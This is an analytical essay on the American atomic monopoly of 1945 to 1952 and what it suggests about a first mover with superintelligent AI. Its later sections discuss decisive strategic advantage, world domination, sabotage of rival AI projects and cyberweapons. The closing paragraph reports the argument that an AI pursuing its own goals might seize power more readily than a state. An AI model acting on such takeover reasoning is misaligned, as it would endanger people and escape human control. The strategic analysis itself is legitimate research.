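Soviet intelligence began asking about production during the war. Notes from its files in the Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1* include questions about how the Americans separated uranium-235 in the laboratory and in factories, and how far their work on a bomb had progressed. In September 1945 Fuchs told Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence, how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium.

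Even accurate production rates could have led Soviet analysts to overestimate the number of American bombs. Hanford was about to reach 20 kilograms of plutonium a month, enough for three Nagasaki bombs. An analyst who assumed that production would stay at that level would have estimated about 65 bombs by June 1947, five times the real number. In September 1945 Fuchs could not have known that the reactors' graphite would swell, or that Los Alamos would run short of staff and initiators. It is unclear whether Soviet leaders overestimated the arsenal in this way, but if they did, the monopoly would have seemed more dangerous to them than it was.

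### The Soviet arsenal after the first test

The Soviet Union did not yet have an arsenal after its first test. According to Holloway, it had enough plutonium for a second bomb on 1 November 1949 and for a third on 28 December. If each core used as much plutonium as the Nagasaki bomb, the Soviet Union was producing about 3.3 kilograms a month, roughly a third of Hanford's output in its worst period.

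The later Soviet totals are estimates by Norris and Kristensen, reprinted in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The American column in that source gives end-of-year figures rather than the official count, so the table below includes both American counts. The lead and the ratio use the end-of-year figures.

| Year | US, official, 30 June | US, end of year | Soviet Union | American lead | Ratio |
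|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 | 234 | 235 to 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 | 364 | 74 to 1 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 25 | 615 | 26 to 1 |
| 1952 | 841 | 1,005 | 50 | 955 | 20 to 1 |

The American lead in number of bombs quadrupled in three years, but the ratio of American to Soviet bombs fell by more than nine-tenths. Which measure matters depends on what the bombs are for. A larger lead let American planners cover more targets. But however many bombs the United States had, a Soviet Union with 50 could do far more damage to Western Europe, and perhaps to American cities, than one with a single bomb.

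The early Soviet bombs were also hard to use. Burr writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity only in 1953. If a monopoly means being the only country able to carry out a large atomic attack, the American monopoly lasted at least two years longer than the usual dates suggest. The United States had a substantial arsenal during those years.

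American officials did not know how few bombs the Soviet Union had, so they could not rely on its stockpile being small. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already attack the northwestern United States and return home.

### Soviet behaviour before and during the Berlin blockade

The political scientist Paul Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* lists several early disputes in which the Soviet Union gave way. In August 1945 Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to approach the northern island of Hokkaido. In 1946 Soviet troops left Iran about two months past the agreed date, after Iran had appealed to the United Nations. Later that year Moscow stopped pressing Turkey over control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean.

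The United States had at most about ten bombs during these disputes, so Soviet caution did not depend on a large American stockpile. Stalin might have been cautious even without the bomb, since he had reasons to avoid another war so soon after the Second World War.

Holloway argues that the bomb also made Stalin more stubborn. Stalin feared that the United States would use it to extract concessions, and adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" to avoid looking weak. At the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, the Soviet delegation was less flexible, although the Americans had hoped for the opposite.

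The Berlin blockade was the most direct Soviet challenge during the monopoly. When Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western part of the city in June 1948, the United States had about 50 bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and in July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, including Britain. They looked like the aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but the Air Force had not modified them to carry atomic bombs. On 21 July, the military asked Truman for custody of the bombs. Wellerstein recounts that Truman said at the end of the meeting, "This is no time to be juggling an atom bomb around."

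The Soviet Union lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949 without trying to stop the airlift by force. Dingman (1988) writes in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* that in the summer of 1948 American officials doubted that the bombers they had sent had contributed directly to a settlement. As they forgot the details, they came to believe that sending the bombers had worked, and they sent bombers again in July 1950, during the Korean War.

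The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade, but it may have kept it from becoming a war. The airlift's success is enough to explain why Moscow ended the blockade, since the city was no longer running out of supplies. The bomb is more useful for explaining why Soviet forces did not attack the aircraft or seize the city, which they were strong enough to do. Avey thinks fear of an atomic war helped restrain them, but acknowledges little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered it in their decisions about Berlin.

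### Proposals for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended by starting a preventive war, which is a war meant to stop an opponent from becoming more dangerous later. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, who had been out of office since July 1945, reasoned similarly, according to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Defense Department's files.

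The idea of attacking first also reached the White House. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the December 1947 final report of the board that evaluated the Bikini tests. Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the board, and several senior officers served on it or advised it. The board concluded that attacking first was the only generally effective defence against atomic bombs, and that the country should revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression".

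The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider the change. They put brackets around the relevant paragraphs and told him that the decision was political. In a covering letter, Forrestal described a possible law that would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" before an atomic attack took place, in order to prevent it.

Truman did not adopt the proposal. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman wrote this after deterrence had become the accepted purpose of the bomb, whereas planners in the 1940s had thought mainly about winning a war. Still, the remark fits what Truman did at the time, since he kept the bombs out of military hands during the worst crisis of the monopoly.

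The most prominent public calls for preventive war came after the American monopoly had ended. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the country should be willing even to institute "a war to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, removed him from his post.

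The mistaken forecasts probably made it easier to refuse in the late 1940s. An official who believed the CIA in the summer of 1949 thought there were most likely four more years to decide, but there were only weeks.

There were also practical objections, since the United States had few bombs ready for use and knew too little about the Soviet atomic sites to be sure of stopping the programme. *Historical Trends on Preemption* nonetheless gives most weight to a strong American moral aversion to starting wars. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made a preventive war seem less necessary.

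### A wasting asset

If the Soviet arsenal was going to grow, American leaders had a reason to settle disputes while they were still well ahead. The historian Marc Trachtenberg used the phrase "wasting asset", meaning one that loses value with time, in the title of an article on American strategy and the changing nuclear balance from 1949 to 1954. He returned to the subject in *Making Grand Strategy* (1999).

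Trachtenberg finds this reasoning in NSC-68, a policy paper that officials sent to Truman in April 1950. He argues that NSC-68 aimed to build a military advantage so large that the Soviet Union would withdraw from some of the territory it controlled without a fight. That goal would be more aggressive than containment, which historians often describe as the paper's purpose.

The government never carried out that policy. It started to rearm in late 1950, after the Korean War began, but needed two years to change the military balance. By then Truman was about to leave office. By the end of 1954 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had settled for defending the existing borders. Trachtenberg thinks that Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, might have taken a much harder line if the forces had been ready sooner.

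The numbers partly support this account. The American lead in bombs was already large in 1950, so a shortage of bombs alone cannot explain the wait. The country was also short of troops, overseas bases and fuel. Dingman notes that when the Korean War began, no aircraft equipped for atomic bombs was stationed outside the continental United States, and that Strategic Air Command planners expected to need three months to bomb the Soviet Union into submission.

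The American lead was of little use in the limited war in Korea. The United States had about 299 bombs, but they did not deter North Korea from invading in June 1950 or China from joining the war that autumn. According to Holloway, American officials who studied the use of the bomb found few good targets in Korea and feared that attacking bases in China would spread the war. Their European allies strongly opposed using it. Some Chinese leaders also argued that their alliance with the Soviet Union would deter an atomic attack. The Soviet Union had only about five bombs at the time, but even that small arsenal may have made the American one less useful.

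Historians disagree about whether the Soviet bomb helped cause the Korean War. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more, and the dates fit his view better. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to attack. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, when he still had only enough plutonium for two more bombs.

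### Whether nuclear superiority gives leverage

Political scientists have compared many disputes to look for a general answer. They distinguish deterrence (keeping an opponent from acting) from compellence (making an opponent change course). Most agree that nuclear weapons help with deterrence, at least against an attack on the country that owns them, but they disagree about whether the weapons help with compellence.

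*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) studied more than 200 threats that countries made between 1918 and 2001 to force a concession, and found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such threats work best when a country can seize what it wants or can punish a refusal without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons do neither, because they destroy territory instead of capturing it, and using them does serious political damage to the country that uses them.

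The Arms Control Association's review *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* gives success rates of 20 percent for threats by nuclear states and 32 percent for threats by others. Having a nuclear monopoly over the target made no statistical difference. The sample is small, however. Nuclear states succeeded ten times, which implies about 50 attempts, so six more successes would have raised their rate to 32 percent. The figures are therefore better evidence against a large advantage from nuclear weapons than against a small one.

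Other scholars do find an advantage, and Avey summarises their work in *Tempting Fate*. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states tend to prevail in crises against nonnuclear opponents, and to do so quickly. Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis. Trachtenberg, and separately Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, concluded that the American lead brought real benefits in the crises of the early Cold War.

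Part of the disagreement comes from how each study defines success. Beardsley and Asal include cases in which an opponent backs down from its own demands. By that standard, Berlin looks like an American success because the Soviet Union gave up the blockade. But the United States was resisting a demand there rather than making one, so the case offers little evidence about whether an atomic monopoly can force concessions.

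Avey's count is also evidence against a large effect. From 1945 to 2010 there were 16 wars between a nuclear and a nonnuclear state, and 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. These totals are not adjusted for how often each kind of pair had a serious dispute, so they cannot measure how much the bomb deterred. But they do show that nonnuclear states often fight nuclear ones. Avey argues that they can do so if they keep the danger to the nuclear state low enough that using the bomb would do that state more harm than good.

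The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that a country needs enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, and that any beyond that add nothing to its security. The argument fits the years after 1949 better than the monopoly. Until 1949 the Soviet Union had no bombs with which to destroy the American arsenal, and the United States was trying to build enough for its first war plans.

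### Why the United States held back

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the monopoly. According to Holloway, it also made no explicit nuclear threat against the Soviets under Truman. There are three main explanations.

The argument that the United States had too few bombs is most convincing for 1945 to 1947, when the stockpile was 13 or fewer for most of the time and the crews could have prepared even fewer. It is weaker for 1949. Avey writes that in mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, a higher rate than Operation Ajax suggests. At that rate, they would still have needed 25 days to prepare all fifty. Accuracy was also poor. In the 303 practice bombing runs that LeMay ordered after taking command, half the bombs would have fallen more than 10,100 feet from the target. Harmon's committee had assumed an error of 3,000 feet.

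American policy did not become much more aggressive as the stockpile grew, even when the country had more than 800 bombs in 1952. This suggests that a shortage of bombs had not been the only obstacle, but the later years are weaker evidence because the Soviet Union could by then retaliate against Western Europe.

Moral and political concerns made the United States less willing to use the bomb throughout its monopoly. Truman called the bomb a weapon for killing civilians, allied governments feared its use, and many Americans thought it wrong to start a war. Still, in September 1948 Truman told his military advisers that he prayed he would never have to decide to use it, but that he would if necessary. He objected more strongly to starting a war than to using the bomb in one the Soviet Union had started.

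Soviet conventional strength made any war unattractive, whoever started it. Avey cites a British estimate that in March 1949 the Western powers could muster only ten divisions and some brigades against a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home. Many were below full strength, and American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division, but these weaknesses did not offset the Soviet advantage in numbers. In November 1948 Truman approved a paper that estimated Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

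The Soviet army also raised the number of bombs the United States needed. A few dozen might have been enough to threaten an opponent that could not strike back, but the Soviet Union could respond by occupying France and Germany. The West was weak on the ground partly because it had chosen to demobilise, so the United States had some control over this limit.

The moral and political explanation best accounts for why the United States refused to wage preventive war, because it holds for both the small arsenal of 1947 and the much larger one of the early 1950s. The other two explanations better account for why the monopoly produced so few concessions, since a threat of atomic war was less convincing when the United States expected to lose most of Western Europe in the first months. They also make it hard to judge how firmly moral objections restrained Truman, because no American war plan ever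 gave him the option of a quick and easy victory.

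## What the case shows about a first mover with superintelligent AI

Several writers on artificial intelligence use the American atomic monopoly as a precedent. They expect AI to become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and to invent weapons or other technologies that no rival could match. The first state or company to control such an AI, the first mover, would then have a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination".

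The United States was the first country to build an atomic bomb, and two years later it had 13. A sceptic can take this as evidence that inventing a powerful weapon gives little advantage until its owner can make enough of it.

### Bostrom's use of the bomb

Bostrom compares the leading project's head start over the next one with the length of the takeoff, his term for AI's progress from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the next project is months behind, the leader completes it before its rival begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time.

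To estimate likely head starts, Bostrom measured six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | Gap between first and second (months) |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 |

Even a short head start could be enough if progress speeds up towards the end. In Bostrom's example, an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead finishes when its rival is six months in, still three months short of that point.

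Bostrom returns to the bomb to ask whether a leader would use such an advantage. He writes that during the monopoly and for some time afterwards, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been "in a position to achieve" one. It could have made an all-out effort to build up its arsenal and then threatened to destroy any rival atomic programme, or bargained for an international agency with its own atomic monopoly. Bostrom thinks the enormous toll of conquest helps explain why the United States did not try, and that a leader able to disarm everyone without bloodshed would be more tempted.

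"In a position to achieve" is the more accurate description for the early years, because the stockpile figures show that the all-out effort would have had to come first. They also show that the table's 49 months for the fission bomb leave out the time each country then needed to build an arsenal.

### Later uses of the case

The fullest study of the bomb as a guide to AI is *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), which mostly stops at the end of the war. Ord reports that soon after the war officials expected to make six gun-type bombs and 10 to 12 implosion bombs a year. But the stockpile grew by 11 bombs in fiscal 1946 and 1947 combined, about half of what the forecast implied for implosion bombs alone. Ord's list of topics for a sequel on the Cold War includes spying and nuclear accidents but not the growth of the arsenal.

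The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the comparison most directly. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon to wreck their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape retaliation, perhaps by finding every missile submarine or shooting down every missile. They think a first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. But they note that the pursuit of an atomic monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence, and they expect rivals to sabotage a leading AI project before it succeeds.

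In the online post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in atomic weapons would be decisive and a two-year lead probably would not, and he asked for corrections. The United States had 13 bombs two years after its first test and about 175 after four, which supports his doubt about a two-year lead. The counts don't show that four years was enough, since the officers who studied an attack with 133 bombs did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender.

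A commenter replying to Christiano argued that the United States could not have asserted superiority during its monopoly, because it had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948 and could not mass-produce them until after 1950. That date is too late, since the factory-made Mark 4 entered the stockpile in March 1949. They concluded that the bomb is a poor analogy for AI, because anyone who has written a program can copy it at almost no cost. The small stockpile can support either side of the argument, since it suggests that a new physical weapon takes years to matter, but AI might not need such a weapon.

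In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested, without stockpile figures, that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. The United States could not have built them fast enough, because it added only four bombs in the year to June 1947. Another participant doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled a country that had recovered from the German invasion of 1941.

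### The sceptical argument

These objections can be combined into one argument:

1. The United States acquired a large number of bombs only years after the first.
2. The delay came from physical production.
3. Technologies invented by AI would face a similar delay.
4. Rivals would catch up or find a response during it.

If all four premises hold, a first mover could not turn an invention into world domination before others stopped it.

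### Whether a large number had to take years

The United States let its wartime effort lapse in 1946, which a government racing for an advantage would not have done. The lapse caused about half of the shortfall in 1947. But effort alone would not have produced a large arsenal much sooner. At the Army's forecast rate of three bombs a month, the stockpile would have reached 100 in June 1948, about five months before it actually passed that number.

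Better designs would have made more difference. If each core had needed half as much plutonium as the Nagasaki bomb's, Hanford's output would have been enough for about 95 bombs by June 1947. The country might have had about that many by then if Los Alamos had given priority to new designs in 1945 and its suppliers had kept up with the other parts. The peacetime lull therefore explains part of the delay, but even a determined effort would probably have taken about two years to build a stockpile that large.

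A first mover may also not need a large number of weapons. Two bombs helped end a war with a country that was close to defeat, and a new technology might do more with each use. A participant in the exchange with Christiano proposed measuring a weapon by the time it takes to destroy each target, instead of by its cost or explosive force. By that measure, one program that shut down a country's power grid and military communications could be more effective than a hundred bombs.

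However, a first mover facing a nuclear power might need to do much more than the United States did. In 1947, the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to answer an attack. A first mover that wanted to dominate today's nuclear states would have to disable almost all their weapons, since one surviving missile submarine could destroy several cities. Sam Winter-Levy, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, says the search for submarines covers tens of millions of square miles of ocean. The research institute LawAI adds that nuclear weapons might resist interference by AI partly because they are so simple; the first bombs contained no computers.

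### How much of the delay was physical

Ord divides the work of the Manhattan Project into "insight", the sudden progress that talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that comes from money and labour. By cost, the project was mostly grind. About two-thirds of the money went on construction and only 8 percent on all the scientific work.

The grind of production was also harder to predict than the design. In July 1941 a British committee estimated that a uranium bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of what the Hiroshima bomb used. It expected a plant that could make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. A superintelligent AI might make better estimates, but the British case shows that a design can be roughly right years before anyone understands what it will take to produce.

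By 1947, part of the problem was a shortage of expertise, because so many experienced people had left Los Alamos. An AI with their skills could have run as many copies of itself as the available computers allowed. But people would still have had to machine the parts, and the AI could not have slowed the decay of the polonium in the initiators.

Insight can also reduce the amount of laborious work needed. Separating uranium isotopes took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The wartime project abandoned one possible method, the gas centrifuge, a spinning cylinder that separates heavier from lighter molecules, after practical troubles. Small teams made it work after the war with existing engineering techniques, and Ord estimates that it is about 50 times as efficient as the other approaches. With better ideas in 1943, the project might have been able to replace much of Oak Ridge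 with a far smaller plant. Better cores had a similar effect after 1947, when they accounted for about half of the stockpile's growth.

The delay was therefore physical, but its length depended on what the designers knew. Faster research could have shortened it without any new factories.

### Factories run by AI

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has estimated how much AI could speed up physical production. *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines build things almost atom by atom.

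For the first stage, *The industrial explosion* multiplies three rough gains: individual workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. The paper rounds the product, 12, to about ten. Forethought thinks this tenfold rise could happen within a few years. In the second stage, the robots and their factories could double about once a year.

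Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry. As Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* explains, the method uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Under that assumption, the economy would double roughly every year, even with heavy regulation.

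These rates are extraordinary for a whole economy but not for a single weapon. A stockpile that doubled once a year would take 3.3 years to grow from 10 to 100. The American stockpile doubled about every eight months between June 1947 and June 1950 because the government could give one product priority over others. A fast-growing economy would help a first mover mainly by giving it more factories and materials to divert to a new weapon.

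The growth would also need time to start. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. At the average rate, a thirtyfold increase would take nearly fifteen years, although growth differs widely between types of robot and AI could speed it up. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026) on a forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

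AI research would probably accelerate before factories did. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots every one to four years. Robots also take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI. A first mover might therefore have many new designs before it had the means to produce them.

### Faster research

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. It lists the atomic bomb among the past century's inventions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a speed-up might happen if, for example, 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person designed their own successors around the clock. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit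 into a year.

If both research and production became ten times faster, the 40 months that the United States took to reach 100 bombs would shrink to four. If only research sped up, the gain would depend on how much production work better designs could remove. The first mover could also choose among many inventions and build the one easiest to produce. The United States did not have that choice in 1945, because every atomic bomb needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

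The faster-research objection therefore weakens the sceptical argument considerably, because the slow build-up of one weapon is poor evidence about the quickest weapon a superintelligent AI could find.

### Software

Software avoids most of the production delay, since a cyberweapon based on AI's hacking abilities would not need a plutonium plant like Hanford. Binder reported in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. AI's hacking abilities were already strong enough that the US government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

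A group can also gain a long lead from ideas, without building a factory. Bostrom's example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academic researchers discovered two of its main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

One commenter on Christiano's post objected that AI would still have to "make atoms move" to do serious harm. Another answered that it could do plenty of harm by moving electrons. Both have a point, since an attack on computers can stop a power station, but occupying a country or shooting down missiles takes equipment. Even software has some physical limits, because running thousands of copies of an AI takes chips and electricity.

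Easy copying also makes the leader more vulnerable to theft. After Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed plan of the implosion bomb, the Soviets still had to make the plutonium. A thief who stole a cyberweapon, or the AI that designed it, would have something ready to use. Ord estimates that atomic secrets leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. The slow production that kept the American arsenal small also protected the American lead from spies, and a first mover with software would not have that protection.

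### What rivals could do in the meantime

A rival's first weapon does not end the leader's advantage. At the end of 1952, the Soviet Union had about 50 bombs and the United States had about twenty times as many. The United States had reached 50 in the first half of 1948, at least four and a half years earlier, which is slightly longer than the gap between the two countries' first tests. Slow production had held back both countries.

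AI might make a lead grow instead of shrink. Bostrom notes that a project far enough ahead could hide its methods, sabotage its competitors or move to technology they could not copy. The first superintelligent AI might also go unnoticed. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, it probably would not produce a sign as clear as the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet test.

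Rivals have some advantages that Stalin lacked. Several already have nuclear weapons, so they could threaten a leader without first catching up in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that satellites can easily observe a large AI facility and that a rival could attack it with computer code or missiles before it produced anything. The threat would have to come early, since a leader that had already built effective defences might ignore it.

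In 1945 the United States led in both atomic science and industry, but the first country to develop superintelligence may not have the greatest industrial capacity. In the January 2026 Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial race that followed.

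A company would start from a much weaker position. In Grace's reading group, Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If AI made the team a thousand times as productive, its output would be worth about a trillion dollars a year, but the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thought a government would be more likely to seize such a company's assets than to submit to it.

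The claim that rivals would respond in time is the hardest part of the sceptical argument to judge from the atomic case. The United States never tried to stop the Soviet programme by force, so the record cannot show whether the Soviet Union would have responded soon enough against a leading power willing to attack.

### A worked example with a four-year lead

Suppose a rival builds its first weapon 48 months after the leader does. The time in which the leader has at least 100 usable weapons and the rival has none is then:

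months with an arsenal and a monopoly = 48 − months the leader needs to reach 100 usable weapons

A hundred bombs is a round number somewhat below the minimum of 123 that American planners set in 1945 for a war with the Soviet Union.

| Months to reach 100 usable weapons | Months with 100 before the rival has one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 44 |
| 12 | 36 |
| 24 | 24 |
| 40 | 8 |
| 48 | 0 |
| 60 | None: the rival's first weapon comes 12 months earlier |

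The American case is closest to the row for 40 months by the official count. If we count only bombs that crews could prepare within ten days, the United States probably never had 100 while it was the only atomic power.

A first mover that produced its weapon in four months would have 44 months, more than five times as long as one that took 40. This is why software and AI-run factories matter so much to the argument. But this result assumes that the rival's delay stays fixed. If spying cut that delay to 24 months and the leader still needed 40, the rival would have its first weapon 16 months before the leader had 100. A first mover also gains from AI only if it speeds up more than its rivals do. If AI made both sides ten times as fast, the leader would need four months and the rival 4.8, leaving a lead of less than one month.

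The calculation changes again if the rival also needs 100 weapons before it can respond. When both sides take the same time, *T*, to reach that number, the leader is the only one with 100 for:

(48 + *T*) − *T* = 48 months

In that case, slow production delays the leader's advantage but does not shorten it. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest when a rival can deter the leader with a few weapons, or with other kinds of weapons the rival already has.

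### How far one case can guide expectations

Ord warns against fitting conclusions too closely to the atomic bomb and recommends comparing it with other technologies, such as radar, code-breaking and semiconductors. The choice of case matters because the atomic gap was the second longest of the six in Bostrom's table, and three of the others were four months or less. With a four-month lead, even a weapon that took only half a year to produce would not be ready before the lead ended.

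The American stockpile shows that the first owner of a revolutionary weapon does not always have a decisive advantage immediately, but it does not establish a minimum delay for other technologies. The bomb depended on materials that hardly existed in usable form, while a cyberweapon, a drone and a new missile defence would each have different bottlenecks. A forecaster using this case would have to replace the 40 months with an estimate for the particular technology and the 48 months with an estimate for the particular rival.

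American restraint is an even weaker guide to how a superintelligent AI would act. One participant in Grace's reading group pointed out that a government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, while an AI pursuing its own goals might accept it. Bostrom similarly argues that a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a state to use a decisive advantage, because it might not value caution and would not have to hold together a coalition of people with different interests.
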